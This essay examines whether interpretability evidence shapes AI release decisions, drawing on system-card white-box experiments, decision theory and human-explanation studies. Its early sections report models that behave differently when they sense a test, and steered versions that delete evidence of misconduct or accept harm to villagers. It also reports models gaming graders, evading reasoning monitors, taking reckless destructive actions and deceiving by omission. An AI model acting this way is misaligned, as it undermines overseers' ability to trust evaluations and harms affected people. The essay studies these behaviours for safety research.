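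In one honeypot, the model reads company emails showing that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the evidence, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the vectors, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. It didn't reason about the deletion first, which is unusual for a misaligned response, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning as well as reducing its suspicion of a test.

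As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features. These reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance would not have had the same effect. But the random vectors had the same length as the chosen SAE features, and the researchers did not standardise the length of the vectors made from prompt pairs. Google DeepMind's team reports that the best vector came from a prompt pair, so the random vectors may have been a poor control for it.

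Suppressing a vector could have removed something besides awareness, such as ethical caution. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 of the automated audits, and steering with several of the vectors again made the model behave worse. In one audit, where a mine was poisoning the water of nearby villages, the unsteered model recognised that it was being tested and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model kept production going and treated the villagers' illness as acceptable. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions but did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

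These features explain little of the model's behavior when it isn't steered. The researchers collected 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, feature activity distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones slightly better than chance. Anthropic stresses that this result is weak.

### How much of the improvement was real?

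Google DeepMind's team concludes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic, by contrast, found no evidence that the model wanted to fool anyone, and suggests that noticing a test may remind the model of its principles.

On the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4 by about 11 percentage points. If steering removed the model's awareness of being tested and did nothing else, that awareness could account for eight or nine of those points. In the research-sabotage test, it could account for only a few points out of more than 40. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so good behaviour on them was already weaker evidence.

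Anthropic emphasises that even the worst steered results were no worse than those of earlier models. On the honeypots, the steered model and Sonnet 4 differed by only two or three responses in 100, which could easily be due to chance. The research-sabotage result is much better evidence of a real improvement. The SAE comparison also gives some support, since a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active during training.

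The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, that awareness of being tested was probably not the main reason for the better scores. Sonnet 4.5 had improved even in situations that could easily have occurred in real use, where it had no way to know it was being tested. Anthropic had "some residual doubt" about several results but remained confident that the model was more honest and less harmful than its predecessors.

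### What the release depended on

Anthropic decided how strict the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 should be based on the model's dangerous capabilities, as its Responsible Scaling Policy requires, rather than on internal findings. Sonnet 4.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.1 on many capability tests, and Anthropic could not clearly rule out that it would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3, the same level as Opus 4.1.

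Anthropic doesn't mention the white-box results in explaining this choice, although the card's opening summary attributes the decision to release the model to the testing as a whole. It also doesn't describe any retraining, delay or restriction that resulted from the white-box findings. It calls for more realistic tests and recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

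The findings may have affected how much Anthropic trusted its next tests. Simon Willison quotes a passage from the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 in which Anthropic declines to report full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku had often said that it recognised these scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. The Sonnet 4.5 work made that expectation more plausible, but Haiku's remarks would have been reason enough to distrust the results.

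### Internal methods in later system cards

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. It also used internal methods to follow up on cases, found by behavioural tests, where the model had deceived by omission, for example by leaving out concerning information about Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic tried activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another and the output) on Claude Opus 4.6.

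Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a white-box section. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, says the researchers used gradients to find the SAE features that mattered causally. It lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the researchers also searched the activations for unspoken awareness of testing and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

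Some findings from June 2026 add information that was not in the models' written output. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, but the internal evidence helps explain them. Clearer instructions might be enough to prevent such actions if the model didn't realise they were out of bounds, but are less likely to help if it knows and acts anyway.

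Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarised the same card, reports that in coding environments where models were especially likely to cheat the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. The model almost never put this awareness into words, so transcripts would largely have missed it. The awareness seems to have affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging, but not the code itself. The finding is also hard to check without written admissions to compare it with.

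Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on behaviour, though Anthropic considers the trend worth watching closely. The latest Claude card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also includes white-box work. But when Anthropic publicly introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it based its claim of low misalignment on the automated behavioural assessment.

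OpenAI seems to rely more on what its models write. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on alignment and monitoring, with sections on deception, misbehaviour in realistic work environments, and "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it. No heading in those chapters mentions model internals. OpenAI measures metagaming in the model's written reasoning, although its researchers warn elsewhere that metagaming may not stay readable there.

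That warning has become more pressing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's November card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models' written reasoning becomes less reliable, white-box evidence will be more valuable, provided that someone can show it is accurate.

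Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that monitor the internals of Google's Gemini models for misuse. The decision to use these probes concerned how to protect a model in use, not whether to release it.

### What did change estimates and safeguards

In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had used white-box assessments in its testing for about a year, but it changed the estimate because of how the models had behaved.

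The risk remains "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks these decisions are usually good, but outsiders can't trace them to a particular result. The restrictions mainly concern dangerous capabilities. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, mostly for biology and cybersecurity.

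OpenAI gives a clearer example of a test leading to a change. Testing showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem. Anthropic's account of the Sonnet 4.5 release doesn't let readers trace the white-box results to a change in the model.

### The missing comparison

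Without a comparison group, it is hard to say what the internal work added even to the estimate of risk. Sonnet 4.5's remarks and the reports from both outside testers had already suggested that the model's awareness of being tested was distorting the results. The steering experiment gave a rough measure of that distortion, but a team without access to activations could perhaps have produced one too by making the scenarios more realistic.

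Anthropic had tried something similar in its audits, using a second model to reject unrealistic messages before they reached Sonnet 4.5. This filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The steering experiment on audits did not use the filter, so it is unknown how much steering would have added to the filter's effect. Google DeepMind's team argues that steering will have an advantage as models improve, because realistic scenarios will become very hard to build. Comparing steering with realistic scenarios on each new model would show whether this is happening.

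A developer could make this comparison by giving the same unreleased model to two teams, only one of which could examine its internals, and asking each for a risk estimate and a recommendation. A simpler version would have one team record its estimate before and after seeing the internal results. This would show whether the results changed the team's estimate, but not whether the new estimate was better, because a real model's flaws aren't known in advance, as a model organism's are. Incidents after release are a partial check, but they come late and may be rare.

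Developers also choose which investigations to run and which to publish. Anthropic includes disappointing results in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Suppressing awareness had no effect in the financial-crimes test, and the SAE comparison found no features related to deception or secrecy, though Anthropic says this does not rule them out. But readers cannot know how many other attempts found nothing, or whether Anthropic left out a result because it was embarrassing. Karvonen and colleagues' complaint about missing transcript-only comparisons also applies here.

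Selective reporting can hide successes too. A system card mainly describes the released model, so it may not mention a fault that researchers found inside an earlier version and removed. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4 when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. The final version was less sensitive to this suppression, and had improved in ways that did not depend on that awareness. Anthropic does not explain whether internal findings guided any of the training between the two versions. If they did, interpretability may have influenced the model long before the release decision.

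## Why is it hard to get from a circuit to a decision?

A release team needs to know how a model will treat many different users, and what to do while the answer is uncertain. A circuit usually describes how the model handles one kind of prompt, so even an accurate circuit can leave the team with no reason to choose one action over another.

### One kind of prompt, one next word

Orgad and colleagues point out that many mechanistic studies of language models look only at the prediction of a single next token, whereas people use models to write long answers. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for example, explains how GPT-2 Small picks which of two names comes next, but not how it would write a paragraph about those two people. A developer worried about dangerous medical advice has to deal with answers of several hundred tokens, where an early choice affects everything after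 it.

Small changes to a prompt can matter too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that attention heads that look alike on individual inputs can behave very differently when compared across every nearby input within a set range.

### Parts that match no familiar concept

A radiologist wants to know whether a model's diagnosis depends on medically relevant signs, and a developer wants to know what caused an error. Orgad and colleagues complain that current methods for finding circuits instead tend to produce findings like "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

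SAE features are easier to read, but even a single example can involve too many for a person to read all their descriptions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used 425,984 features in Gemma-2-2B, and between about 10,700 and 31,100 of them received a nonzero score on a single example. Keeping only the highest-scoring few leaves part of the computation unexplained.

Some computations may have no familiar description. When there is one, it can suggest a remedy. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them, which could be addressed by adding photographs of fish without people. They also describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only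 in retrospect, and their explanation gives no obvious advice to someone deciding whether to rely on the model's sums.

### Finding one mechanism does not rule out others

If an auditor finds and disables a circuit that makes a model approve faulty code, the model may still approve faulty code through another mechanism, just as editing several unrelated attention heads could make a model more truthful. A release decision often depends on a claim that something is absent, such as that the model has no way of deceiving its users. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

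The online essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* proposes a stricter test for explanations. For a defined set of inputs, researchers should be able to determine whether the behaviour can ever occur without the mechanism, and whether the mechanism can ever be active without the behaviour. The first question matters more for safety, because monitoring or removing the mechanism is not enough if the behaviour can occur without it.

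A circuit with a high average score may still fail to explain a model's dangerous answers. Suppose a circuit accounts for the model's answers on 95% of prompts, and the model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000. Every dangerous answer could be among the 5% that the circuit does not explain.

### When should a warning change the decision?

Even reliable evidence that covers the right inputs does not determine how much risk is acceptable. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model would cause a loss of 100 units, and holding back a sound one would cause a loss of 20. The other two outcomes would cause no loss.

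Releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and holding it back has an expected cost of 0.9 × 20 = 18. Without further evidence, the developer should release it. Holding it back becomes the better choice only if the probability of a flaw, *p*, satisfies

100*p* > 20(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/6

The threshold of about 17% comes entirely from the costs, so no amount of detail about a circuit would reveal it.

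Now suppose the developer can use one of two tools that look for the flaw.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the model is flawed | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of an alarm if the model is sound | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of a flaw after an alarm | 31% | 12% |
| Probability of a flaw after no alarm | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Best decision after an alarm | Hold back | Release |
| Best decision after no alarm | Release | Release |
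| Expected cost | 5.6 | 10 |

With tool A, the developer holds back a sound model 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time, at an expected cost of 3.6, and releases a flawed one 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, at an expected cost of 2. The total is 5.6, so the tool is worth up to 4.4.

Tool B also carries information, since its alarm raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 12%. But it has no value for this decision, because 12% is still below the threshold. The developer releases the model whether or not the alarm sounds, and the expected loss stays at 10. Acting on the alarm would raise the expected loss to 12.2.

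This is an example of the value of information, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use to evaluate explanations. In terms of costs:

value of a signal = lowest expected cost without it − average of the lowest expected costs after seeing it

A tool that is worthless for one decision can be useful for another. If holding back a sound model cost 12 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 10.7%. Tool B's alarm would then justify holding the model back, and using the tool would lower the expected cost from 10 to about 9.3.

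Real developers don't know these error rates precisely. With the original costs, an alarm should change the decision only if the tool flags flawed models at least 1.8 times as often as sound ones. Treutlein and colleagues' audit cleared both of its benign models, but a method that raises false alarms on half of benign models would also have a 25% chance of clearing both.

### Who needs what?

The developer in this example needed an error rate, but other audiences need other kinds of evidence. Orgad and colleagues describe what would be useful to each.

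| Audience | A decision they might make | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Change the training data or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, and methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
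| End users | Trust or override an answer | A short reason in everyday language |
| Auditors and policymakers | Enforce rules | A summary of the whole system |

A circuit is most useful to the first group, which can also run the necessary follow-up experiments. Other groups would need someone to explain the circuit to them, and they often lack the access or expertise to check the explanation.

Auditors also have needs that better explanations would not meet. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, presented at a 2025 workshop, draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of more than 400 tools. It finds that the tools concentrate on evaluation and offer little support for other parts of the work, such as discovering harms and communicating results.

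Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability for policymakers by whether it makes oversight more practical, for instance by making it cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators include in their reports narrow, reproducible evidence from a model's internals, tied to specific safety claims. It presents this as a hypothesis to test in a two- or three-year pilot. Limiting the evidence to specific claims is sensible because evaluators can then measure how often the method gets each kind of claim wrong.

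### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an ideal reasoner who already had a model's input and its answer would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation is valuable only if it helps people use information they would otherwise miss, so researchers have to test it on people.

Most of these tests used simpler explanations than circuits, such as highlighted words. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

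The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may help least on questions that people cannot judge well themselves, which is where auditors most want them.

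Some apparent benefits of explanations have little to do with their content. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reanalysis of another experiment on fake reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These explanations contained little information that people were not already using, and a pilot without explanations could have revealed this.

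Explanations can also raise confidence much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as this difference in accuracy, which is 0.02 here. If explanations affected a release team in the same way, the team would be much more confident in its decisions, but the decisions would be only slightly better.

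Several other studies found no benefit, or some harm:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy stayed at 34% after they saw an explanation of a wrong AI answer. It fell slightly, from 65% to 62%, after an explanation of a right one.
- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was lower among those who read explanations designed to vary in persuasiveness.
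- *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, both with the AI and later on their own.

Explanations have also clearly helped people in some studies. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal and found that AI explanations improved their performance.

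*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can train a model to write explanations that help people decide correctly. Language models are good at detecting AI-written text, but people who read the models' explanations were right only 51.3% of the time, about chance. The team used 21,263 of these human decisions to train a simulator of how people respond to an explanation. They then trained a model to write explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. People who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points better than with the alternatives. The training did not reward the model for describing how it had reached its own answer, so an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The training also required texts with known authorship,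 and developers rarely have such labels for hidden flaws in a model.

Evidence about mechanistic tools is thinner. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared *PatchLens*, which lets non-experts try activation patching in a web browser, with an existing teaching tool, Transformer Explainer. Among *PatchLens* users, 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users, but the comparison of what they had learned was inconclusive. Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested whether SAE features could reveal that a model had been trained on toxic comments, using a language model in place of a human judge. The three most important features contained nearly all the information needed, but showing them raised the judge's accuracy by only two points, and showing five raised it by four. This is another tool-to-agent gap, and neither study shows whether people would make better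 decisions about releasing a model.

### What would a mechanistic audit have to include?

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that mechanistic audits must meet eight requirements. Under these requirements, experts in a field such as medicine or law define what counts as safe, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The explanations are then translated into the field's own concepts, with an estimate of how much of the relevant behaviour each one accounts for. If anyone corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and look for side effects.

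According to the paper, current methods fail two of the requirements. They cannot find circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate circuits faithfully into a field's concepts with measured coverage. Meeting both requirements would solve much of the problem of narrow, unreadable circuits. A regulator would still have to decide how much unexplained behaviour to accept, which depends on the consequences of being wrong.

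Some existing tools address part of the problem. Lan and colleagues built one that uses a language model to check whether a written account of a circuit includes the evidence it should. It could catch a missing control, but it examines only the account, not the network. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) replaces blocks of a transformer with simpler versions and issues certificates that a computer can check. Each certificate gives an upper limit on how far the simpler version can differ from the original and records its coverage on a chosen set of prompts. Andric applied the method to models with up to about 3 billion parameters. It helps measure coverage but doesn't help with translation, because a close copy of a block may be no easier for a doctor to understand.

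### Proving how well a model performs

Another way to handle the unexplained part of a model is to assume the worst case for it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

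The models use a simple algorithm. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to write proofs, which are calculations on a model's weights that guarantee a minimum accuracy. They compared 102 kinds of proof, including these three:

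1. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.
2. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 5, 12, 40, 20, it needs to check only sequences made from 40 (the largest), 20 (the last), and at most one of the others. If the model gets all of those right, it must also get the original right. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.
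3. A still shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It groups together numbers well below the largest and assumes that the most harmful of them is present. This takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade how accurate and simple an explanation is. The proofs also address the problem of absence, because the guarantee accounts for any other mechanism the model might contain. But they require an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers and much harder for a rule such as never helping with a dangerous request.

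The main obstacle is that worst-case errors grow quickly. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a limit for a network with many layers:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer could magnify a difference in its input. If *K* were 3 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the error limit after ten layers would be about 295. The errors might largely cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this without a reason. Even in their one-layer models, Gross and colleagues found that approximating several matrices separately gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee useless.

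Researchers also had to write these early proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but learns a single set of features for many layers. On a model that writes simple children's stories, the method gave a meaningful limit within an MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that affected the same neuron. A crosscoder trained to reduce this overlap kept about 60% of an MLP layer's performance with only the strongest feature at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

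*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) made the proof easier by changing the model. The task was to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani removed the rescaling steps from a model the size of GPT-2 small and replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short programs. The final circuit had only three connections. A solver, a program that checks logical claims, verified that the circuit chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. It also verified that each connection was necessary for some prompts, and that small disturbances to the final activation would not change the answer.

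The result applies to the altered model and those 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports a failure outside the set. Somani also does not claim to rule out other ways the model could do the task. For the very similar task of matching brackets, a circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. A developer could use this approach to build a small component that has to be reliable, but not to certify an existing chatbot.

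### From an objection to a tested change

A doctor who disagrees with a model needs a faster way to correct it than a proof. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes an AI agent that would turn an expert's objection into a change to the model. For example, a model might attribute a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at the patient's age, and the doctor might object that the patient belongs to a group in which it is unlikely.

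The agent would use this reply to form and test a hypothesis about which features or circuits encode the assumption. It would then compare several ways of changing the model, predict their side effects, make the best change permanent, and report the results. After the change, the model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients. Barez would judge the explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether experts like them.

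This is still a research agenda, and current methods do some of its steps badly. Finding where a model stores something is often a poor guide to where to change it, and a correction can turn right decisions into wrong ones.

One of the agenda's own examples also shows that correcting a model based on an accurate explanation could make its advice worse. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model ignored the flight, and the agenda treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. Because the correction would be permanent and affect other patients, the agent would need to test it on cases with confirmed diagnoses, even if the doctor was satisfied.
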